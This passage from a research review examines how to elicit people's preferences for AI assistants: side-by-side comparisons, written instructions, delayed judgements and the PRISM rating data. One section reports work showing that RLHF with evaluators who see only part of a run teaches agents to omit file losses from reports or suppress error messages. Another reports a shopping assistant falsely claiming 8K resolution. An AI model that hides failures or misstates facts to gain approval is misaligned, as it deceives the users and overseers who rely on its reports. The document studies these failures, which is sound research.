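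These gaps are in the direction we would expect if people mispredict what they will want. But they are between different people who answered different questions. Neither kind of help offered hints, so the people who took six moves at a time might have preferred a hint too.

### Differences that matter only side by side

Experience might improve people's answers, but observing a pair of runs usually differs from later use, because the user compares the two side by side and will afterwards work with only one. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that comparing options leads people to overestimate how much some differences will matter to them later.

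In the first study, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group compared four sales figures and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered one figure alone.

| Copies sold | Predicted happiness when comparing all four | Happiness when considering one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
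| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures rated selling 240 copies about five points better than selling 80. Students who saw only one figure were about equally happy with any number of sales above zero. Hsee and Zhang call this overestimate "distinction bias", and they expect it when options differ in degree. When one option is good and the other bad, as with some sales and none, people notice the difference without comparing them. The bias also disappeared when the students imagined getting a grade for the book instead of selling copies, because students know what a B is worth without seeing an A beside it.

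In the folder case, suppose run A takes 50 seconds and run B takes 40. The user who watches both may choose B for its speed, but she would probably never notice the extra ten seconds if she had only used A. She would care about a deleted file that a colleague needed whether or not she had seen both runs.

Hsee and Zhang then tried to separate the effect of comparing from that of imagining. In their second study, some of the 360 students compared four tasks and predicted how they would feel after each one. Each task was to read a list of positive or negative words. These students expected to be happier after reading 25 positive words than after reading 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Among students who read only one list, those who read 25 positive words were no happier than those who read 10 (6.27 against 6.69, not a significant difference). Other students imagined a single task without doing it,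 and their predictions were similar to the reports of students who did it. On this evidence, the predictions were wrong because students compared the tasks, and imagining a single task was about as good a guide to their feelings as doing it.

That result has not replicated well. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated both studies with 824 people. It reproduced the bias for the imagined book sales, but not consistently for the word lists, where participants copied and pasted the words. Only the word-list study had used real tasks and separated comparing from imagining. So people seem to exaggerate differences of degree between imagined options, but there is only weak evidence that comparison alone explains their mistakes about real experiences.

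Hsee and Zhang also tested what people choose, in experiments that Anvari and colleagues did not repeat. They let students in China choose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Among students who were given one combination without a choice, those who wrote about a success were much happier (2.41 against −0.71, on a scale from −4 to +4), and the size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

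These students chose before trying either option. In another experiment, which Hsee and Zhang report only briefly, people sampled both options before choosing, as they would with an observed pair. One option was a picture of an ugly adult with a 72-decibel noise, and the other was a picture of a cute baby with a 78-decibel noise. After comparing the samples, people preferred the quieter option, but they were happier sitting through the one with the baby, so sampling both options evidently did not prevent the mistake.

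Distinction bias could make preference data look better. In the kidney studies, people answered more consistently when they judged the two options to be further apart. If seeing two runs together makes a trivial difference look large, users should pick the same run more often when asked again, and a developer would record a more stable preference that hardly matters in use. None of these studies measured whether this happens. A developer could avoid the problem by having people use and rate each run on a different day, but would then have to deal with people's uneven use of rating scales, which comparisons remove.

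### What the viewer cannot see

Someone who watches an AI system work may not see everything it does. In the folder case, the user might see only run B's final report, and even if she watched the whole run, she might not know which of the deleted files a colleague still needed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web-browsing chatbot whose users rate its answers without seeing the pages it read.

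Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF would learn from such people. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula and replace how good each option was with how good it looks to a person who saw only part of what happened:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\hat{G}_1 - \hat{G}_2)}}, \qquad \hat{G} = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

$G(s)$ is how good a course of events $s$ really is, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability she gives it after seeing $o$. The average of $G$ weighted by $B$ is $\hat{G}$, which is how good the option looks to her, and $\beta$ controls how closely her choices follow $\hat{G}$.

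Suppose two versions of run B both delete the only copy of a colleague's file, but only the first mentions the loss in its final report. A clean job is worth 10 points to the user, and a job that loses a file is worth −10. She gives the first version −10. She sees nothing wrong in the second report and thinks there is a 20% chance that something went missing, so she values that version at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. She will choose the second version nearly every time, and would easily make the same choice if tested again. A developer who trains on her choices would teach the assistant to leave losses out of its reports.

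Lang and colleagues analyse a similar case in which an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, the agent learns to suppress error messages. In another example, the evaluator is too suspicious. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but she takes the lack of one to mean that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read.

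They prove that things can go wrong in only two ways in this setting, although an agent can do both. If RLHF favours some behaviour over the truly best one, then that behaviour must, compared with the best one, either make the evaluator overestimate the agent's work more, which they call deceptive inflation, or reduce her underestimates in a way that makes the job itself go worse, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

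The paper's experiments used a simulated evaluator and no people. In four versions of the software tasks, ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour every time. When the researchers accounted for the evaluator's blind spots in training, it produced the right behaviour in three of the four, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. This correction required them to know exactly what the evaluator believed, which a developer would not know about a real user. The work shows that the problem can arise from perfectly orderly choices, but not how often it does. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by other groups in which RLHF with limited or hurried evaluators led to deceptive behaviour.

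A written description has an advantage here, because a developer who knows that run B deleted the only copy of a file can say so in one sentence. A user who reads that sentence may judge the run better than someone who watched it. This only works for things the developer knows about and thinks to include.

### Judging again after the consequences

Some consequences haven't happened yet when people give their answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgements of a shopping assistant before and after they learned how their purchase turned out.

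Researchers trained two versions of a language model to advise shoppers, using comparisons made by a larger model instead of human judges. For one version, the larger model compared only the conversations. For the other, it also received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution she needed. In one example, the version trained without outcomes told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the version trained with outcomes told her that none of the options had it.

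The researchers then recruited 200 people, half for each version. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the assistant about the products, and decided whether to buy one. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it.

At the end of the conversation, buyers were about equally satisfied with the two assistants, rating the version trained without outcomes 3.74 on average and the other 3.69. Once they knew the outcome, the first version's average fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed almost the same, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. Buyers' initial satisfaction with the first version had no significant relationship to whether they had ended up with a suitable product at a good price.

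A developer who collected only the initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. The participants had done more than watch a recording, since they had used the assistants themselves, but they couldn't check the assistants' claims until somebody told them the answer. Their ratings changed because they had learned the answer, so anyone who tested consistency by comparing ratings from before and after would have mistaken better judgment for instability.

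The purchases weren't real and the researchers had assigned the requirements, so participants were told how their purchases turned out instead of living with the televisions. The study doesn't show how much more their judgments would have changed if they had owned the product for a month, but being told was enough to change them. In the folder case, a developer could wait a week, find out which deleted files people had asked for, and add that information to both runs before asking the user to choose.

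## Choosing between options and describing one's preferences

A developer could have the folder user write an instruction, such as "Don't delete anything important without asking," instead of showing her runs. She may know which files she means, but the assistant has to guess whether "important" covers a colleague's rough notes or the fourth copy of a logo. If she chose between runs, she wouldn't have to define the word, but the developer would have to work out from a handful of choices how she wants the assistant to treat the rest of the folder.

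Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment compares these two approaches by giving one AI agent a person's choices and another agent that person's written instructions.

### Thirteen choices and a paragraph of instructions

The results cover 267 people. Each had to spend at least a minute writing the instructions and could look back at their 13 choices while doing so. Both agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and the researchers tested them on each person's choices in 13 new pairs.

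| What the AI agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent that had no information about the person still got 65% of the questions right, because people often prefer the same lotteries. The instructions added about six percentage points and the choices added about nine. This difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question per person.

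Two choices, rather than all 13, were enough for the agent to match the instructions if the pairs were informative. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payoff, so nearly everyone chose the same way and the agent learned little. It did better with two hard pairs, in which the average payoffs were close. The AI model doesn't seem to have been essential, because a standard economic formula fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75% of the new ones.

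Two pairs from a third group were also enough. These tested whether people follow expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose somebody can have $10 for certain or an 80% chance of $15. Then she can have a 25% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $15. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. If $u$ is how much a prize is worth to her, and winning nothing is worth zero, the theory says that she takes the certain $10 when

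$$u(10) > 0.8\,u(15).$$

Dividing both sides by four gives $0.25\,u(10) > 0.2\,u(15)$, so she should also choose the $10 lottery in the second pair. But many people take the certain money in the first pair and choose the chance at the larger prize in the second.

Ellis and Huang counted how many of four such departures from the theory each person showed. Among people with none, the choices and the instructions predicted about equally well. Each additional departure lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 points and that of the choices by 2.6. The researchers suggest that people with more departures have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. For example, the instruction "avoid risk" fits the first choice above but not the second.

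### Who is better served by which

The choices predicted better than the instructions for 46% of people, the instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the other 27%. *Agentic Interactions* (2025) also finds that people vary considerably in how well they can instruct an AI agent to pursue their aims. It would be useful to know in advance which method will work better for each person.

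However, luck could produce most of this split. The two agents disagreed on about 25% of the new pairs, or roughly three per person, and one of them had to be right each time. Suppose the agent with the choices had a 57% chance of being right in each disagreement, whoever the person was, which is enough to produce the overall gap. It would then come out ahead for about half of people, behind for about 30% and tied for the rest. The link with departures from expected utility theory suggests that some of the variation is real, but 13 questions are too few to tell which method suits a particular person.

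Each person also had to pick one of the two agents to act on their behalf. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than guessing. If luck often decided which agent was more accurate, people could hardly have predicted it. But those who picked the agent with their instructions expected it to be more accurate, when on average it was less accurate for them too, and luck doesn't explain that mistake.

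A developer might give an agent both people's choices between options and their written instructions instead of picking one, but the agent then has to decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did so in 49%. The choices were right slightly more often in these conflicts, so an agent that usually follows the instructions loses some accuracy.

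### Knowing what one wants and finding the words

Ellis and Huang conclude that people's instructions did worse largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that Claude, given the same information and guidance as the person, wrote instructions that predicted about as well as the choices.

This shows that a text can contain the information, but not that people had it in mind and couldn't phrase it, because Claude was summarising their choices. Claude also wrote more than six times as much, averaging 1,546 characters to people's 239. When GPT-5.4 both wrote the instructions and made the predictions, accuracy was 71%, no better than with people's own instructions. It rose to 74% with Claude's text. So the quality of the writing matters, but people may also have written poor instructions because they didn't know what they were basing their choices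 on.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* that people are often mistaken about their own preferences. They asked 50 people who regularly handle work email to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. Each person compared 15 pairs of incoming requests, for 750 comparisons in all, and chose the request in each pair that they would rather have AI help them answer. The 16 requests covered every combination of four features: whether the request was urgent, whether the reply would take much effort, whether the sender was important, and whether the task was routine. In one request, a director needs an updated slide for a call in an hour. In another, the company's chief lawyer wants a long transition plan by the end of next month.

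The participants read about these requests but never saw an AI draft, so even when they chose between pairs, they were choosing between descriptions. The study therefore compares two kinds of hypothetical question, and can't show whether people would have welcomed the help once they saw it.

Effort was the only feature that significantly predicted the choices. Across the 16 requests, the rank correlation between effort and how strongly people favoured AI help was 0.597, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when participants later ranked the four features by importance, urgency came first. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences.

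That description is too strong. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The survey also asked a different question from the comparisons, namely how important each feature was in making an email "worth drafting". Somebody could reasonably think that an urgent email deserves a prompt reply without wanting AI to write it. The figure of zero for urgency also pools everyone's choices. If half the participants wanted help with urgent emails and the other half wanted to handle those themselves, urgency could matter to all of them and still show no overall effect.

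The researchers also point out that people mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their answers to an open question at the end. But people gave almost three times as many reasons per answer at the end, so as a share of all reasons, urgency rose only from about 20% to 23%.

Lai and colleagues compared simple rules for predicting the choices, to measure how much accuracy is lost by relying on what people say. One rule used the survey rankings and gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, a large difference for two features with nearly equal average ranks. It predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly fewer than a rule that weighted all four features equally (58.9%). A rule based on the choices gave effort a weight of 55% and urgency none, and it predicted 61.3%. This comparison favours the choice-based rule, because the researchers tested it on the same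 750 choices they had used to set its weights. A statistical model fitted to some choices and tested on others still predicted 60.5%, significantly better than the survey rule. The choices therefore probably contained more information than the rankings, but always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time.

Stronger evidence, however, suggests that people have some insight into their own preferences. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described in a table by nine features. Participants then reported how much each feature had influenced them. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and compared its weights with the person's report. The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies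 of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*.

Morris and colleagues also showed some people's choices to other participants and paid them to work out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, even though those people had no such incentive. Apparently people know something about how they choose that an observer can't easily infer from the choices.

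Each person in this research made far more choices than in the email study, and the questions afterwards were about those same choices. But the researchers also made reporting easy by naming every feature and providing a scale, whereas the lottery participants started with an empty text box. People may know roughly how much each feature matters to them and still write a poor instruction, because they have to think of the relevant features themselves.

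They also have to foresee the cases the instruction will apply to. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who wrote that a valid email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant had probably not thought of universities. The folder user could make a similar mistake by writing "delete all duplicates" and forgetting that a colleague keeps a second copy of the accounts on purpose.

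Being asked questions seems to help. In the same study, people spent five minutes on one of several methods, and GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new yes-or-no questions. Its predictions were better on all three topics when it had asked people its own yes-or-no questions than when it had read a paragraph they wrote, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral topic. The folder user might also find it easier to answer "Do you ever keep two copies deliberately?" than to think of the exception herself.

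### Conveying values that somebody else supplied

None of these studies can show which method captured people's preferences correctly, because the researchers had no independent record of those preferences. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, solved this problem by assigning people preferences. They had 80 business students imagine working for a company that sold ski trips. A bar chart that stayed on the screen showed how much the company valued different levels of five features, such as cost, the quality of the slopes and the chance of good snow. The students judged trips by the company's values and earned more if they did so accurately.

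Each student answered 18 questions in each of three formats. In the choice format, they picked the best of three trips. In the rating format, they scored one trip from 1 to 9. In the matching format, they saw two trips with one figure missing, such as the price of the first, and filled in the figure that would make the trips equally good. The researchers then calculated which values would best explain the answers and compared those values with the chart.

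| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weight of the most important feature | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Error in the weight of the step from worst to middling | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| Seconds per answer | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 63 | 57 | 43 |

When students chose, they avoided bad features too strongly. On the company's chart, going from the worst level of a feature to the middle one was worth as much as going from the middle to the best, so each step should have carried 50% of the feature's weight. The students' choices implied about 70% for the lower step. Huber and colleagues suggest that students may have ruled out any trip with a very poor feature before considering its advantages, or that falling below the middle level felt like a loss. Ratings showed a milder version of the same bias.

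Matching largely avoided that bias, but it led the students to give the most important feature too much weight, about 53% when the company's figure was 36%. They always filled in a value for that feature, and they probably started from the value shown for the other trip and didn't adjust it enough. The other errors for the most important feature, and the 6% for matching in the second row, were not statistically significant.

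A second study with 60 students used more complicated values, in which some features gained more from the lower step and others from the upper one. Choices overweighted the lower step by 30%, ratings overweighted it by 21%, and matching overweighted its own feature by 23%. The ratings barely reflected whether the company cared more about the lower or the upper step.

In both studies, students were most confident when choosing between options, which was also the format in which they overweighted bad features most. They would probably have shown the same bias if asked again, so a retest would not have revealed it. In the folder case, a user who dislikes interruptions might reject run A because it asked for confirmation fourteen times, even if, by her own standards, saving the files was worth the interruptions.

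Huber and colleagues didn't ask anyone to describe the company's values in writing, so their results can't show whether choices convey values better than written instructions do. The students also knew exactly what they were supposed to convey, whereas a real user has to work that out and may do so while choosing. The experiment does show that people can know the right values and still express different ones when they choose.

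### Testing choices with more choices

This creates a problem for the lottery experiment. Ellis and Huang judged both agents by how well each predicted new choices between lotteries. One agent had seen 13 examples of the same task, and the other had seen a text in a different format. Any habit that affects how people choose, even one unrelated to what they want, would appear in both the examples and the test.

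The ski trips show how this could happen. Suppose trip X has middling slopes and a middling chance of snow, while trip Y has the best slopes and the worst chance of snow, and the trips are otherwise identical. The best slopes are worth 28 points to the company and the best chance of snow is worth 16. A middling level of either is worth half as many points, and the worst level is worth none.

X is worth 14 + 8 = 22 points under the company's values and Y is worth 28, so Y is better. A student who gave the lower step 70% of each feature's weight, as the average choice implied, would value X at 19.6 + 11.2 = 30.8 points and Y still at 28, and so would pick X. An agent that had learned from the student's earlier choices would correctly predict X. An agent with a perfect written account of the company's values would predict Y, and a test based on the student's choices would count that as an error.

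The email study has the same weakness, since it used choices both to set the weights and to test them. Chen and colleagues, in their analysis of the PRISM data, tested people's stated priorities against how they rated particular answers. If researchers instead scored an agent by whether it had followed the user's stated policy, written instructions would have the advantage.

It's hard to say how much of the three-point gap in the lottery experiment comes from this. The easy pairs provide a partial check, because they came closest to having a right answer for anyone who wanted more money. The choices predicted 99% of these answers and the instructions 95%, so the instructions sometimes led the agent to a lottery that almost nobody would want. But only two of the 13 new pairs were easy, and they account for less than one point of the gap.

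The success of Claude's instructions doesn't remove the objection either. They were in the same format as people's own, so the agent could evidently use written instructions. But Claude wrote them from the person's choices, so they could reflect any habits in those choices.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence that a method doesn't necessarily predict preferences better because its format matches the test. Participants in their article recommendation task had five minutes either to label articles as ones they would or wouldn't read, or to answer open-ended questions from GPT-4, for example about their hobbies. They then accepted or rejected new articles. This test matched the labelling task, but the open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions. The study was small, with 20 to 30 people per method, but a few minutes of description can evidently give a model more information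 than a few minutes of examples.

### A fairer test

A fair test would judge both methods by a measure of success that the user would accept and that resembles neither of them. In the folder case, the developer could set up one assistant from the user's choices and another from her instructions. Each would manage the folder for a few weeks without her knowing which was which. The developer could then count the files she restored and the questions she found unnecessary, and see which assistant she wanted to keep. This would take much longer than asking 13 more questions, but it would reveal losses she could not have foreseen when making her choices or writing her instructions.

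Researchers could also extend the ski-trip experiment by giving people a set of values, then asking half the people to make choices and the other half to write instructions for an AI agent to act on. Scoring the agents against the original values would show which method conveyed those values better. This experiment would test only how well people express preferences, because they wouldn't have to discover their own.

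If neither is practical, researchers can at least vary the format of the test. They could use people's choices and instructions to predict their later choices, ratings, and judgments of whether an agent did what it was supposed to do. If choices predicted better than instructions only when the test was also a choice, that would be weak evidence that choices capture what people want.

Such a test should include some exact repeats, because people's consistency limits how well any method can predict their choices. Ellis and Huang based their new lotteries on the old ones but changed the details, so their study doesn't show how often people would have repeated their choices. The choices predicted 69% of answers to the hard pairs. If people would have repeated only 75% of those answers, a better method could have improved only slightly on 69%.

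The most informative cases are those where choices and instructions lead to different predictions. A researcher could show the person both and ask which they stand by. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when the two differ, for instance because the person gave in to temptation while choosing or wanted to look good while writing. Suppose the folder user wrote "always ask first" and then repeatedly chose run B. She might decide that her instruction was too broad, or that she had been impatient when she chose. Counting how many of her later choices each method predicts would not show which explanation was right.

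## How stated priorities relate to ratings of AI responses

Participants in the lottery and email experiments did not judge any AI output. To learn how people's general statements relate to their judgments of behaviour they have seen, researchers need to collect both from the same people. The largest dataset of this kind is PRISM, collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

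### Sliders first, conversations afterwards

Participants began with a survey. They moved a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree" to rate statements, such as one saying it was important for an AI model to be factual and informative. Each slider produced a score from 0 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Seven attributes appeared again later: being factual, helpful, well written, safe and creative, covering different viewpoints, and reflecting the participant's own values. Participants also wrote two to five sentences about how an AI model should behave.

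Most of them then held six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about something connected with their values and two about a controversial subject. They wrote each opening prompt, and up to four models answered it. Participants rated each answer on another slider, from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards they rated how well that model's first answer had done on the seven attributes and how much each had mattered in choosing it.

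Researchers can turn these ratings into choices between pairs of answers. If somebody rates four answers 80, 65, 40 and 30, that implies six choices, because each answer is preferred to all those rated below it. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings because choices can't be converted back into ratings, and because a rating also records how strongly somebody prefers one answer to another. They accept that rating is more demanding than choosing, which adds noise, and that ratings are harder to compare between people.

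Participants took the survey before the conversations, so the AI responses they rated couldn't influence the priorities they set on the sliders. The survey questions were abstract, but 84% of participants had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product.

Slider scores for three of the attributes were too high to distinguish participants well, averaging 90 for being helpful, 89 for being factual and 87 for being well written. Participants differed more about the other four, especially safety and reflecting their own values. Reflecting their own values had the lowest average, at 54. Kirk and colleagues found that the slider scores correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring particular answers. They suggested that the conversations, the models or the task design might be responsible.

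### Longer answers received higher ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied this weak relationship further among the 1,396 participants who went on to hold conversations. They analysed 29,347 answers to opening prompts and used a program to measure twelve features of each. Seven were meant to match the attributes in the survey. For example, the program counted numbers and capitalised words as a sign that an answer was informative, and phrases such as "consult a professional" as a sign of caution. The other five, including length, had no counterpart in the survey.

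The researchers modelled the rating that a person gave to an answer as

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_m + \pi_p + \varepsilon.$$

$\alpha_c$ is the general level of the ratings in that conversation, so the statistical model compares only answers to the same prompt by the same person. $\mu_m$ and $\pi_p$ account for which AI model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. Each $x_k$ is a feature, measured in standard deviations, and its weight $\beta_k$ is the difference in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature.

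| Feature of the answer | Rating points per standard deviation | Matching attribute in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | none |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 | helpful |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | none |
| Freedom from defects such as a cut-off ending | +1.58 | well written |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 | safe |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | none |

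Length had the largest weight, although the survey never asked about it. The original team had tried to keep length from affecting the ratings by telling the models to use no more than 50 words, but the median answer had 57. Length mattered less when people later compared two answers from the same model, but it still added 1.84 points.

Chen and colleagues didn't vary length while keeping the content fixed, so the weight on length could reflect a liking for length itself or for what tends to come with it. Longer answers usually contain more, and participants perceived them as more informative and as covering more viewpoints. The twelve features, the model and the screen position together explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within a conversation.

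### Rewarding what one had called important

If people's stated priorities describe how they judge, somebody who says that safety matters more to her than other attributes should reward safe answers more than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary with the person's priorities:

$$\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}.$$

Here $S_{ik}$ is how important person $i$ considered attribute $k$ compared with the other six. The researchers subtracted the person's average importance score and divided by the spread of their scores, so that someone who puts every slider near 100 doesn't appear to care more about everything. If $\gamma_k$ is positive, people who prioritize attribute $k$ more also reward it more in their ratings.

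For safety, the general weight on cautious phrases was 0.05 and $\gamma$ was 0.20. Someone who placed safety one standard deviation above their own average would rate a response about a quarter of a point higher if it was one standard deviation more cautious. This small effect could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all seven attributes, $\gamma$ was 0.09 (p = 0.30), so the researchers found no general relationship between how important people said an attribute was and how much they rewarded the matching text feature.

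They then replaced the text features with a measure of how factual, safe, creative and so on other participants had perceived each AI model's answers to be. This time the average $\gamma$ was 0.93 (p < 0.001). People who prioritised factual answers, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others perceived as factual.

People who find a model factual usually also find it helpful and well written, and the average correlation between these perceptions across the 21 models was 0.92. People might therefore have been favouring models that were good overall, whatever priorities they had stated. But when the researchers mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing a person's priority for safety with how creative others found the model, the average $\gamma$ fell to −0.06. Some of the relationship also remained after they removed what the perceptions of all the attributes had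 in common.

A coefficient of 0.93 is still small compared with the gap between a person's highest and lowest ratings for the same prompt, which was typically 52 points. Stated priorities account for very little of that gap.

### Poor self-knowledge or mismatched measures

One explanation for the result with text features is that people don't know what they respond to. They might say that accuracy matters most when their ratings actually depend on a confident tone. Another is that people know what they want, but the researchers measured something else.

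In the folder case, suppose the user says carefulness matters most to her, and a researcher measures it by counting how often the assistant asks for confirmation. Run A scores highest because the assistant asks fourteen times. The user thinks run C is more careful because the assistant lists everything it plans to delete and lets her check the list once. If she prefers run C, the researcher would record that she doesn't reward carefulness, even though her choice matches her stated priority.

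The evidence somewhat supports the second explanation. Most of the text features were only weakly related to what participants perceived. For example, the count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. When Chen and colleagues used a measure closer to people's perceptions, the relationship with stated priorities appeared. It should not have appeared if people had no idea what they cared about.

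But the better measure, each model's reputation, also had a statistical advantage. It averages many people's opinions over many answers, which removes much of the noise, while a text feature describes a single answer. A less noisy measure will usually show a stronger relationship even if it's no closer to what people mean. The researchers also tried an intermediate measure, which combined all twelve text features in the way that best predicted people's perceptions. Its average $\gamma$ was 0.42, but it predicted new perceptions poorly, and when they tested all three measures together, they couldn't clearly distinguish it from either of the others.

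People may also mean different things by the same word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read the 1,500 participants' descriptions of ideal AI behaviour. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion and some the inclusion of unpopular views, so no single measure of factuality would suit them all. People also distinguished between what an AI model should do by default and what it should do if asked, which they can't express with a slider for the importance of safety. Coding the descriptions involved some judgment, and two people who coded the same ones agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

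The qualities people rate highly also depend on the request. Length affected ratings more when the prompt was long or the subject controversial. A person could want short answers about recipes and long ones about abortion, so a single rating of how important length is to her would misrepresent her preferences.

The survey didn't let people say whether they liked long answers, so the large weight on length isn't evidence that they have poor insight into their judgments. These results don't show that they have good insight either. To test self-knowledge properly, researchers would need to ask people about length beforehand, then show them answers that differ in little besides length.

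### Asking for shorter answers

After each conversation, participants wrote a few sentences of feedback, and some brought up length themselves. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. They found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

People who asked more often for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation. The relationship was nearly as strong when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing ratings they had already given. People's relative priorities among the seven survey attributes added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length.

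The analysis was exploratory. An independent coder's check suggested that the rules missed about four out of five requests, and that about a quarter of those they flagged were false alarms. Oddly, requests had no detectable relationship with the weight given to length in the same conversation.

Unlike a slider, a request for shorter answers names a concrete property instead of a broad attribute, and people make it after reading some AI answers. Either difference could matter, but the data can't separate their effects. If only the wording matters, a developer could ask the folder user in advance how many confirmations she would accept, but if experience matters too, it would be better to ask her after she has watched run A.

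### How much it helped to know the person

Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helped predict which of two answers she would rate higher. They started with a model that used everybody's ratings but no information about the individual, and it was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added one kind of personal information at a time.

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
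|---|---|
| Stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, matched to how others perceived each model | +0.02 |
| Reasons the person gave in other conversations | −0.17 |
| Feature weights estimated from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| The person's liking for particular models in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's requests about length and formatting | +0.13 |
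| No personal information, but a better general model | +1.11 |

The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points, or one more correct pair in about 770. Only the gain from requests was clearly above zero, and the researchers didn't correct for having tried so many sources. Improving the general model helped over eight times as much.

The table doesn't show that observation generally works better than questions either. A person's earlier ratings predicted her later ones clearly better than her survey answers did in only one of six direct comparisons, and that was mainly because the survey answers had made the prediction worse.

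People do seem to differ in what they reward. The researchers' statistical model suggested that roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, assuming that the weight on length is normally distributed across people. But those people are hard to identify from about six conversations each. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. The correlations were almost as low in simulated data where people did have stable differences of the estimated size, so the low figure reflects the shortage of data and doesn't show that people judged at random.

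A study with more comparisons per person had more success predicting people's choices. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each choose between 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices correctly predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices, and training on 15 choices was enough to predict about 70%. Adding the survey answers didn't reliably improve the predictions.

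The number of pairs can't fully explain why personal choices were more useful here. In PRISM, six prompts with four answers each yield up to 36 pairs per person, more than twice the 15 that worked fairly well for literature. But those pairs come from only six prompts, and some of their outcomes follow from others, since anyone who rated A above B and B above C must also have rated A above C. People may also differ more about fiction than about answers to everyday questions, and Chung and colleagues found very little agreement between readers.

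Their survey asked how important a gripping plot and rich characters were, but the texts were excerpts of about 150 words, too short to contain much of a plot. Human writers also produced most of them, so the study compares stated taste with choices between texts, not with judgments of how an AI system behaves. It still shows that survey answers can add little even when a person's choices are quite predictable.

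### Training models on the ratings

Two years after the original survey, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 participants and had each of them compare four versions of a language model. They trained one version on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another on the pooled ratings plus the individual participant's own. A third received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was the ordinary model with no PRISM data.

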